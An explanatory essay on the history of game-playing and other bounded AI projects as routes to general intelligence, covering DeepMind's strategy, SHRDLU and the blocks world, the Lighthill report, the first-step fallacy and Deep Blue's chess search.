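# Bounded AI projects and game-playing milestones as a route to artificial general intelligence

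## What the strategy is and why researchers adopted it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match people across most or all intellectual tasks. Many researchers have tried to reach it through a series of bounded projects. A bounded project has fixed rules, a defined goal and an agreed measure of success, such as beating a champion at a board game. When the team reaches the goal, it applies what it has learned to a harder problem. Computing pioneers were writing game-playing programs before AI was a recognised field. The company most closely identified with the strategy is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014.

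Hassabis had already been a chess prodigy, a video-game designer and a neuroscientist when he took his business plan to investors. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, he recalled that the plan was first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). "Solve intelligence" meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant especially science and medicine. The founders' first project was much more modest. They trained software to play early Atari video games, and the company then moved on to the board game Go (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, Fast Company Middle East, 2026). Its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

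Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) described what he thinks the plan has produced. He credits AlphaGo's methods with opening the way to AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and to systems that prove mathematical theorems. But he concedes that the scientific models are "highly specialized", and he thinks the breakthroughs he wants, such as limitless clean energy, will need general systems that can find connections between subjects and propose new hypotheses. His proposed route to AGI starts with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which would supply world models (learned representations of how the physical world behaves), and adds AlphaGo's techniques for search and planning. The general system would use specialised programs as tools, calling on AlphaFold, for example, when it needed a protein's structure.

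This is a company's anniversary post, and its recipe supports the original plan less than its tone suggests. Bounded projects supply the planning and the tools, but the breadth comes from Gemini, which was trained on text, images, audio, video and code (though Hassabis says that recent versions also use some techniques from AlphaGo). In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, Hassabis goes further and says he has no doubt that foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, will form the backbone of any AGI. He leaves open whether enlarging them will be enough or whether the field needs a few more breakthroughs.

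### General systems, narrow systems and milestones

Researchers had the ambition to build AGI before the term existed. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. They complain that people now use it as shorthand for all sorts of highly capable AI, and that this ambiguity feeds subjective claims about progress.

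Definitions of AGI differ in how demanding they are. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires a system to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes among its definitions an occupational one, under which a system must do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Hassabis sets a higher standard than any of these, requiring every cognitive capability of the human mind, including Einstein's. He suggests training a system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. A system could meet the occupational definition and fail that test, so any claim that a project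 brought AGI nearer depends on which definition is used.

A narrow system is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, that its makers built or trained it for. The usual example is a program that plays only chess. Bounded projects have mostly produced narrow systems.

A milestone is the publicly recognised result that a bounded project aims at. The organisers of RoboCup, a football tournament for robots, distinguish in their *Objective* between a grand challenge, whose accomplishment has significant social impact, and a landmark project, which does little for society or the economy by itself but counts as a major achievement for the field. Robot football is a landmark project. In *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues also call it a standard problem, meaning a shared task on which researchers can combine and examine a wide range of technologies.

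### The techniques in brief

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit the task. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that took in the pixels on a game screen and estimated the future reward from each possible joystick action.

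They trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A program that receives +1 for each point it wins at Pong and −1 for each point it loses will, after enough games, tend to move its bat to where the ball is going. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so a backgammon program, for example, always faces an opponent of about its own strength.

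Tree search chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing where they lead. A chess program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on for several turns. It scores the positions at the ends of these branches with a formula called the evaluation function, then picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. AlphaGo kept a form of search but used neural networks that learned how to judge positions.

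A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After "the capital of France is", it should give a high probability to "Paris". Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

### Why put bounds on a problem

The plainest reason for the strategy is that software can repeat a task in a game many times very quickly. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) describes starting a doctorate with a plan to build robots that would learn from their mistakes. Each robot would have had to attempt each task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes an attempt. Three thousand attempts of three minutes each would take more than six days, even if the robot didn't break down, as it usually would, or start behaving differently as its batteries ran low. Togelius turned to games because a computer can play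 millions of board-game moves in a second.

Games also provide a score, which a reinforcement learning algorithm needs as a number to maximize. Hassabis gave "clear objective functions" as one reason DeepMind began with games. The score also helps researchers see progress. By his account, DeepMind's program spent months losing 21–0 at Pong, and he wondered whether the company had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which might have been luck, then several, then whole games. With a vaguer goal, the team could hardly have noticed the improvement. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes a similar effect in speech recognition in the 1980s, where an efficient, well-defined test let researchers measure and pursue small gains instead of waiting for infrequent evaluations. Clear tasks also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

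Games also made it easier to compare AI with people. Go already had professional players, ranks and champions, whereas Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure AI against humans across ten mental faculties, propose recruiting a representative sample of adults and giving them the same tasks under the same conditions. However, comparing results in a game doesn't account for how the players learned it. Togelius points out that DeepMind's Atari programs played each game millions of times in training, which no person does.

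Fixed tests also make it harder for researchers to overstate their progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts the grand claims of AI's early days with the Common Task Framework, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted in the late 1980s. The benchmarks that grew out of it set one learning problem, split the data into training and evaluation sets, fix a metric, and rank the results on a public leaderboard. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the framework answered an influential criticism that the field was falling for glamorous theory and neglecting actual performance. A match against a champion has much the same effect. AlphaGo played in front of a very large audience, so its developers could not have credibly presented a defeat as a success.

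When Hassabis turned to science, he kept looking for problems of this kind. He told Manyika that he wants a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn the structure of that space from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. He says a great many problems fit. But he also says the hardest part of science is asking the right question, and it is difficult to see how to score that.

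### Other routes

Researchers had other possible routes to general intelligence. One was to build a complete but simple creature. In the 1980s, many roboticists turned to machines that could walk over rough ground or grasp odd shapes, hoping to learn what intelligence is by building things that act in the world. Another was to design a whole mind at once. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis, in a talk in San Francisco in August 2010, rejected two versions of this: writing down all the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's physical networks. He proposed borrowing the brain's broad methods of processing information instead. The approach that now dominates is to train one model on very broad data, from which it develops a wide range of abilities. At Stanford, Hassabis called the success of language models probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen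 years, because he had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in any world, real or simulated.

### What a milestone can leave behind

A project can deliver one of four kinds of gain without the others. People tend to ask whether a milestone was a step towards AGI, but that question does not distinguish between them.

System transfer, the most demanding kind, requires the finished system itself to perform well on tasks outside its project. A Go program would show this by playing decent chess with no new training.

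Method transfer requires only that the techniques are useful for other problems. Hassabis says this was the reason for choosing Go. He describes reaching champion level as "an aside"; he wanted an approach interesting enough to reach that level, which might then generalise.

A milestone's evidential value is how much we learn from reaching it about how close we are to general AI. A feat's reputation is a poor guide to that value. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed with Kasparov, who could compete with the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car. Steady improvement on a score can also be weak evidence. In a car-racing competition that Togelius describes, the early leaders evolved neural networks to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries kept it there with hand-written rules and used learning only to pick up the shape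 of the track. Togelius calls this clever engineering, but says we learn very little from it about intelligence in general.

A success can also attract money, people and tools, even if the system and its methods have no further use. DeepMind raised £2 million at the start, according to Hodson, and Google bought it for $600 million two years before the match in Seoul. Plaat writes that after the match, many start-ups appeared and existing technology companies took up AI research.

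The backgammon program TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, shows how far these gains can diverge. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to list their values in a table, so Tesauro used a neural network to predict the outcome from any position. As *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) explains, the program played against itself, and training reduced the difference between its predictions at successive positions and the actual outcome. Suppose the network gave one side a 60% chance of winning and, a move later, 50%. The first figure was probably too high, so training lowered it slightly. Training corrected the last prediction in each game using the final result, and over many games the corrections spread back to predictions for the opening.

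TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon, according to Mnih and colleagues, but it could do nothing else, since its inputs described a backgammon board. An analyst in Tesauro's paper called the algorithm "smart" and thought it learned much as people do, but its success at backgammon did not predict success even at chess. Researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers had less success, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push play into varied positions and make the value of a position change smoothly. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* called it an open question whether anyone could repeat the result in another domain. *Leveling the Playing Field* found little discussion of the program in the general media of its day. In 2013, however, Mnih and colleagues used TD-Gammon's design as the starting point for their Atari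 network, so an assessment made in 1996 would have underrated how useful the method was for other problems.

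## The blocks world and why it did not grow

Around 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to approach general intelligence through a different kind of small problem. They wanted programs with common sense, and they thought puzzles and games called for too little of it. They proposed to work with "micro-worlds", settings so simplified that a programmer could describe everything in them. The best known was the blocks world, which contained a table, a box, and some toy blocks and pyramids. Their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* called the blocks world better suited to their studies than puzzles, games or theorem-proving.

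Minsky and Papert explained the idea to ARPA, the agency later renamed DARPA, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). An engineer who studies a machine may first assume that its parts are perfectly rigid and frictionless. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance to vibration at one frequency. The engineer takes this as a hint that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency and builds a slightly more realistic model to study it. Minsky and Papert believed that everyday thinking also relies on many such simplified models. They guessed that a machine could get its bearings in the real world with "less than a million statements", though collecting them would take many years.

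The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, criticized this research. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they wrote that researchers hoped to approach an understanding of the real world by gradually making the separate micro-worlds more realistic and combining them.

### How SHRDLU carried out a command

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, the program that seemed to show that the plan could work. It controlled a simulated robot hand on a screen and took typed instructions and questions in English. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) includes a long sample conversation. Early in it, while the hand was holding a big red block, the user told the program to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and "put it into the box".

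The program looked up each word in its dictionary and began to parse the sentence, or work out its grammatical structure. Its grammar was a set of programs, one for each kind of unit, such as a clause or a noun phrase. These programs identified the sentence as a command with two parts joined by "and". As soon as they had parsed a noun phrase, other routines checked whether it made sense, so the parser could drop a nonsensical reading before it reached the end of the sentence.

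"The one" stands for a description, so a special routine searched the recent text for a phrase that could supply it. The routine first looked for a contrast. In "the big red block and the little one", "little" contrasts with "big", so "one" must mean "red block". The command contained no such contrast, so the routine used the most recent phrase containing a noun, which made "the one" a block. The program deduced from its stored facts that the block in the hand was the big red one. It then compared heights, calculated from the stored sizes, and chose a taller blue block.

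A separate routine interpreted "it" by searching for candidates in the same sentence and then in the previous one. If the routine had to search the previous sentence, it scored each candidate for plausibility. For example, a grammatical subject scored higher than an object, and the element in focus got an extra 200 points. Winograd called these values "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful". For this command, the program took "it" to mean the taller block and printed that assumption for the user.

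Next came planning. Winograd had written a rule for each kind of goal, and a rule could set further goals of its own. For this command his rules give roughly the following plan:

1. Find a free space in the box for the blue block.
2. Empty the hand, by finding a space on the table and setting the red block down there.
3. Clear anything off the top of the blue block, move the hand to the centre of its top and grasp it.
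4. Move the block to the space in the box and let go.

The program completed the plan before anything moved on the screen. If a step failed, perhaps because the table was full, it went back and tried another way, such as putting the red block on top of something else. Parsing and answering a sentence took 5 to 20 seconds.

### What Winograd supplied by hand

Winograd supplied almost everything the program used to carry out that command. He wrote the grammar, the definitions for a vocabulary of about 200 words, and the list of adjectives that contrast with each other. He specified that "in" means "contained in" for a box but "part of" for a stack. He also entered the size, shape, colour and position of every object, so the program never had to recognise a block by sight. The rules and definitions for this one subject filled more than six times as much memory as the description of the scene.

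A user could add a little to the program's knowledge by, for example, defining a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, which the program could then build. But it had no knowledge of blocks beyond what people had given it. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example. When the user told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

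Minsky and Papert warned ARPA that SHRDLU would not work as well if the user changed the subject, and that the sample conversation used most of its vocabulary. The program could not even discuss how the faces of a block relate to its edges. The conversation was therefore weaker evidence than a match against a Go champion, who looks for the moves a program handles worst. Nobody in this conversation was trying to make SHRDLU fail.

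### Why enlarging it failed

The next step was to add more of the world. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* listed a demonstration combining language, vision and action among its milestones. They had already described the deeper difficulty in 1970, with an example from a children's story. Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that treated Janet's statement as true would wrongly conclude that the ball was bad. One that recorded only that Janet thought it was bad would also be wrong, since she wants the ball and is trying to make Bill value it less. To follow the story, a program needs some understanding of ownership, wanting things, how children compare sweets with toys, and why people say things they don't believe.

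SHRDLU's facts about size and support are almost useless for understanding bargaining. A programmer also couldn't write a self-contained "bargaining world" and attach it to the blocks, because bargaining involves so much else. Minsky and Papert admitted that the list of things to include looked endless at first, but insisted that it was "only large".

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that micro-worlds failed because they left out the background of human concerns that everyone shares, not because they were too small. Physicists can study a simple, isolated system and later join it to others because the same laws govern them all. Business and the theatre are not separate systems of that kind, since each makes sense only against the shared background. On their account, adding more micro-worlds would never supply that background.

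Later events fit the Dreyfus brothers' diagnosis. By the mid-1970s researchers had to tackle common sense directly. Minsky proposed "frames", data structures that listed what to expect in a standard situation such as a child's birthday party. According to the brothers, these did not solve the problem either. Winograd lost faith in AI and went on to teach Martin Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science course at Stanford.

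Programs also faced a combinatorial explosion, because the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. Suppose a program must combine three facts to answer a question and has no guidance about which three. With 10 facts there are 10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 120 possible trios, and with 100 facts there are 161,700. With a million facts, the upper limit of Minsky and Papert's guess, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. A computer that checked a million combinations every second would need more than 5,000 years to get through them, and far longer if the question needed four or five facts.

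SHRDLU escaped this because Winograd's rules specified what to try next. The rule for grasping an object, for instance, directed the program to the rule for emptying the hand. A larger world would therefore need more guidance as well as more facts, and somebody would have to write all of it. Minsky and Papert had seen theorem-proving programs perform respectably on a restricted body of knowledge and then grind "to an exponential stop" as the restrictions loosened. They were betting that better-organised knowledge would succeed where faster searching had not.

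### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, for an opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey alongside several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

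Lighthill divided the field into three. He saw respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain and nervous system. He called the "bridge" category between them building robots. It included programs that solved problems in games or on imaginary table-tops, and its supporters hoped it would unite the field. He found this category the most discouraging. He found that programs worked when their authors put in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem, and that general-purpose programs were always disappointing. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment.

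He added a postscript about SHRDLU, which he knew had revived many researchers' optimism. He admired Winograd's thesis and thought it had given the psychology of language a new direction. He also praised the programming languages that had come out of this kind of research, so he recognized what the first section called method transfer. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table-top. He wrote that any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

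Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that Lighthill had misdescribed the middle category. Sutherland saw it as basic research with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it.

The British government accepted Lighthill's view and ended its support for AI research in most universities. According to a later introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Some research continued, but the next attempt at a major effort began in September 1982 with a meeting whose findings became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing initiative.

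Lighthill was right about SHRDLU, whose methods never extended to a wide range of subjects. His record on the rest of the field is mixed. He reported a widely held view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and nobody did. But recognizing handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach" to him, and computers now do it routinely.

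### The first-step fallacy

The blocks world became a standard example in a broader argument about early success in AI. Minsky and Papert had invited this argument in the abstract of their 1973 proposal. They wrote that the steps towards a comprehensive theory must include close study of very specific phenomena, and they based their confidence in this strategy partly on "past successes".

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already criticised this kind of inference. His own work on machine translation had convinced him that computers could not translate to a high standard, and he warned of what he called the fallacy of the first step. His argument can be set out as follows:

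1. A computer does something, though badly, that until recently nobody thought a computer could do.
2. Many people conclude that a little more work will enable it to do the same thing well.
3. But the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well.
4. So the first success is a poor guide to how much work remains.

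Dreyfus, who returned to the argument in 2012, went further. Bar-Hillel's version concerns the length of the road, while Dreyfus questioned whether there was a road at all:

1. To call a success a "first step" towards AI is to assume that a route leads from it to AI.
2. The success itself doesn't show that such a route exists, since a serious obstacle may lie ahead that nobody has noticed.
3. So limited early success is no basis for predicting eventual success.
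4. If AI turns out to be impossible, then talk of incremental progress towards it makes no sense.

He added that there was no reason to believe that researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. His brother Stuart had compared the researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the monkey analogy and lists this mistake first among four fallacies that lead to overconfidence about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. When a machine does something amazing in one area, she writes, people often assume that the whole field is that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, she identifies common sense as the recurring obstacle. *Foundations of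 Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes the same mistake as believing that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward domain-general AI.

These versions conflate two claims. The weak claim is that early success does not guarantee later success. The much stronger claim is that no continuum exists, so improving narrow systems brings general intelligence no closer. Calling the continuum a fallacy could mean that nobody has shown it to exist, which is close to the weak claim, or that it doesn't exist, which is the strong one.

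### Replies to the argument

Papert had answered Dreyfus's earlier attacks on AI in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Later events provide stronger replies to Dreyfus.

One is that the argument gives no way to tell a false start from a true one in advance. The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, was a rival to the symbolic approach that produced SHRDLU. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that critics made essentially the same objection to both, that each could solve certain easy problems but nobody had reason to think its methods would extend to the complexity of the real world. In 1970 the first-step argument would therefore have counted equally against both approaches. By then most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because of a book by Minsky and Papert, and the symbolic approach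 had almost all the resources. Yet neural networks, with many more layers and far more data and computing power, eventually produced what Mitchell describes as all the major AI advances of the 2010s.

Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, followed the same pattern. Lighthill called it the most notorious of AI's disappointments, but in 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines.

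The other reply is that programs now do many of the things that the critics thought they couldn't. Language models in 2025 and 2026 can talk about almost any subject and follow a change of subject. They can explain why Janet runs down Bill's ball. They can also handle a problem that Winograd used to show how much knowledge translation requires. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. French has different words for a male and a female "they", so a translator has to use more than grammar to work out whether the word refers to the councilmen or the women.

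This is strong evidence against Dreyfus's broadest doubts, but much of his case against micro-worlds still holds. Language models learned these abilities from enormous amounts of text about everything at once, not from programmers writing out common sense and joining the pieces together. In their 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers had argued that common sense might be a skill based on whole patterns, which rules and symbols would fail to capture, and they considered neural networks a possible alternative. Their best argument was against one way of building AI, and Dreyfus extended the doubt to AI as a whole in his later statement.

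The weak claim, that early success guarantees nothing, still holds, because SHRDLU was a real success that led to no general system. However, an early success can still be evidence of progress toward one. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the method behind the success can be scaled up, and Winograd's hand-written rules could not be.

The strong claim doesn't hold as a general rule. One of Mitchell's examples of a supposed first step was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its successors have improved across a wide range of abilities, and GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain scale described in the first section. A system that people dismissed as a false first step can therefore turn out to be an early stage of something much more general. This doesn't show that narrow programs lead to general ones, because GPT-3 was already far broader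 than SHRDLU. But anyone who makes the strong claim about a particular project has to identify the obstacle and explain why the project's methods can't overcome it, as Lighthill did when he argued that SHRDLU's methods would run into the combinatorial explosion.

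## Deep Blue and Watson, built to win public matches

Minsky and Papert turned to the blocks world partly because they thought games required too little common sense. Other researchers expected far more from chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, early leaders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that a chess program interested them only as an attempt to simulate human thought, so it had to find good moves for the right reasons.

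The mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, was more guarded. He argued that because people generally assume chess requires thinking, a program that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could do so would have general intelligence and a temperament of its own, and it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the passage and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979. If Hofstadter had been right, beating everyone at chess would have been an almost ideal milestone, because only a general system could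 have done it.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A perfect program would follow every possible game to its end and work backwards from the results, but there are far too many games for this to be possible. According to Ensmenger, a master-level game lasts about 84 turns, counting both players, with about 38 legal moves at each. That makes about 38⁸⁴ possible games, a number with 133 digits.

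A real chess program looks only a limited number of plies (turns by one player) ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. A typical function counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, adjusts for well-placed pieces, and subtracts Black's total from White's. If White is a knight ahead but a pawn behind, the score is about +2.

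The minimax rule turns these scores into a choice of move. It assumes that White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the program looks two plies ahead:

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
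| B | −1 | +9 | −1 |
| C | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Move B could lead to the best position for White, scored +9, but only if Black blunders. Black will choose the reply that leads to −1, so B is worth −1 and White plays A. In a deeper tree, the program works the same way from the bottom up, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, the rest of that branch can't affect the choice. In the example, the program works through the table as follows:

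1. It scores both replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +3, so alpha is 3.
2. It scores the first reply to B and gets −1. Black can now hold White to −1 or less after B, which is worse than A, so the program skips the other reply.
3. It scores the first reply to C and gets +4, which leaves C in the running. The other reply brings C down to +2.
4. It plays A, having scored five positions instead of six.

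If the program had looked at C's replies in the opposite order, it could have skipped another one. The saving therefore depends on trying the strongest moves first. With 38 moves at every turn, a four-ply tree ends in 38⁴ = 2,085,136 positions, but alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to score only 2 × 38² − 1 = 2,887 of them. Newell, Shaw and Simon used the technique in 1958, and several others seem to have found it independently, including John McCarthy, who had helped found and name the field of artificial intelligence.

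Searching to a fixed depth has a weakness called the horizon effect. If the last move searched is a queen taking a pawn, the position looks good for the side that captured the pawn, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programs guard against this by continuing to search through captures and other forcing moves until the position settles.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue was an attempt to search chess moves very fast. Its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had built a predecessor, Deep Thought, as a graduate student in the 1980s. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if someone made an earlier type of chess machine about a thousand times faster. Such a machine could look only about four plies further ahead, because even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, the square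 root of 38.

The 1997 machine had 30 processors, each with 16 chips that Hsu had designed to generate chess moves and evaluate positions. Ensmenger reports that together they could evaluate 200 million positions a second, enough to search an average of six to eight moves ahead.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the opening game to an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. He also won the first game of the rematch in New York in May 1997. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the machine's play in the second game shocked even its developers. Kasparov resigned the sixth game after 19 moves and lost the match 3.5–2.5. His title was not at stake. IBM dismantled the machine soon afterwards.

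Deep Blue won by one point over six games, which is weak evidence that it was the better player, and Ensmenger notes that it never played enough games to earn a rating. Later programs on ordinary computers removed any doubt that machines could beat the best people. Still, the match surprised some experts. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that a year earlier he had told a class of AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

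The result clearly refuted Hofstadter's guess. Writing between the two matches, Davis noted that Deep Blue couldn't talk about poetry, but also couldn't say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. All it could do was produce a very good next move. In the terms of the first section, its system transfer was nil, even to questions about chess. Davis thought that Kasparov had won in 1996 because he could step back from the game and work out where the machine was weak. That ability was not enough for him to win a year later, but a general reasoner would still need it outside chess.

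After the 1996 match, Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, since a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the Spokesman-Review article that carried his remarks, also quotes the philosopher John Searle, who compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Simon disagreed with both men and was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined a huge search with some ability to discard useless lines. But he admitted that when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, he had expected it to succeed through selection rather than brute force.

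Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, so he lowered his opinion of it and took the second of Shannon's options, narrowing his idea of what requires thought. People often complain that sceptics do this whenever a machine succeeds. The complaint has little force here, because he had said in advance what else a champion program would be able to do, and Deep Blue could do none of it.

The IBM team made no larger claim. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan asked whether the difficulty of beating people at chess revealed something about the limits of AI. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, replied, "This chess project is not AI." Kasparov's essay for Time, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describes his surprise when the machine gave up a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match, a move he thought wonderful and "extremely human". He later learned that it had searched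 far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. Behaviour that looks like strategic judgement to a world champion can come from search, so impressive moves are a poor guide to how a system works.

### Fruit flies and racing fruit flies

Long before Deep Blue, AI researchers justified their interest in chess by comparing it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists use for much of their research. The comparison came from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) thinks Kronrod may have used it to defend himself against physicists, who resented the computer time he was spending on a telegraph chess match between Moscow and Stanford. McCarthy dates the remark to about 1966 in that paper and to 1965 in other writings.

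McCarthy explained the comparison between chess and fruit flies in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989). Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can keep a thousand flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. The aim is to learn about heredity rather than to improve flies. Chess was likewise supposed to be a cheap and convenient way to learn things about intelligence that would apply elsewhere.

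In the abstract for a talk, McCarthy (1988) complained that computer chess had become more of a sport than a vehicle for science, with too much effort going into faster hardware and programming tricks. Most of the programs had not led to a scientific article. After Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies, there would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

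He supported the joke with three abilities that he thought programs would need for harder problems, and that tournament programs did without:

- **Selecting moves.** People consider only a few promising moves in each position. Early programs did this too, but around 1969 programmers began to have them examine every move.
- **Learning from similar positions.** An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Its successors rejected the same bad moves millions of times apiece.
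- **Dividing up the board.** People analyse the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately, then consider how they interact. McCarthy suggested a board of 8 by 32 squares, on which people would play almost as well as usual, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

He conceded that chess programs played better once they examined every move, because the early ones had sometimes discarded good moves. He also acknowledged that Deep Blue examined only some of the moves deep in its search tree.

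The later history of Go partly supports him. He predicted that Go programs would have to select moves, since a position can offer up to 361 of them, and AlphaGo did. But he also believed that Go absolutely required a way to divide the board. AlphaGo won without a separate mechanism for this, so if it needed to divide the board, its networks learned to do so from games.

McCarthy also proposed that organisers strictly limit the computing power of the programs they admitted, perhaps to one second per move on a single model of personal computer, so that a better program would have to contain a better idea. The proposal is useful well beyond chess because it addresses what had gone wrong, which was that the rules of chess fixed everything except computing resources, so teams could improve their programs by using more powerful hardware.

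### How tournaments favoured deep search

Ensmenger offers a fuller explanation, based less on the game than on the habits of the people who played it. Shannon had described two ways to keep the search tree small. A program could examine every move to a limited depth, or follow only the promising lines, as a person does. He preferred the selective method and expected brute force to be slow and weak. But brute force was the method he described in detail, and programmers could copy it.

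Chess culture then helped brute-force search to spread. Players already recorded games in a standard notation, so programmers had a large stock of openings, endgames and puzzles to test each change on. Numerical ratings let them show a program's improvement more convincingly than people working on language or reasoning usually could. Programs also competed in annual tournaments, and after the brute-force program Chess 4.0 won the early American computer championships in the 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective methods.

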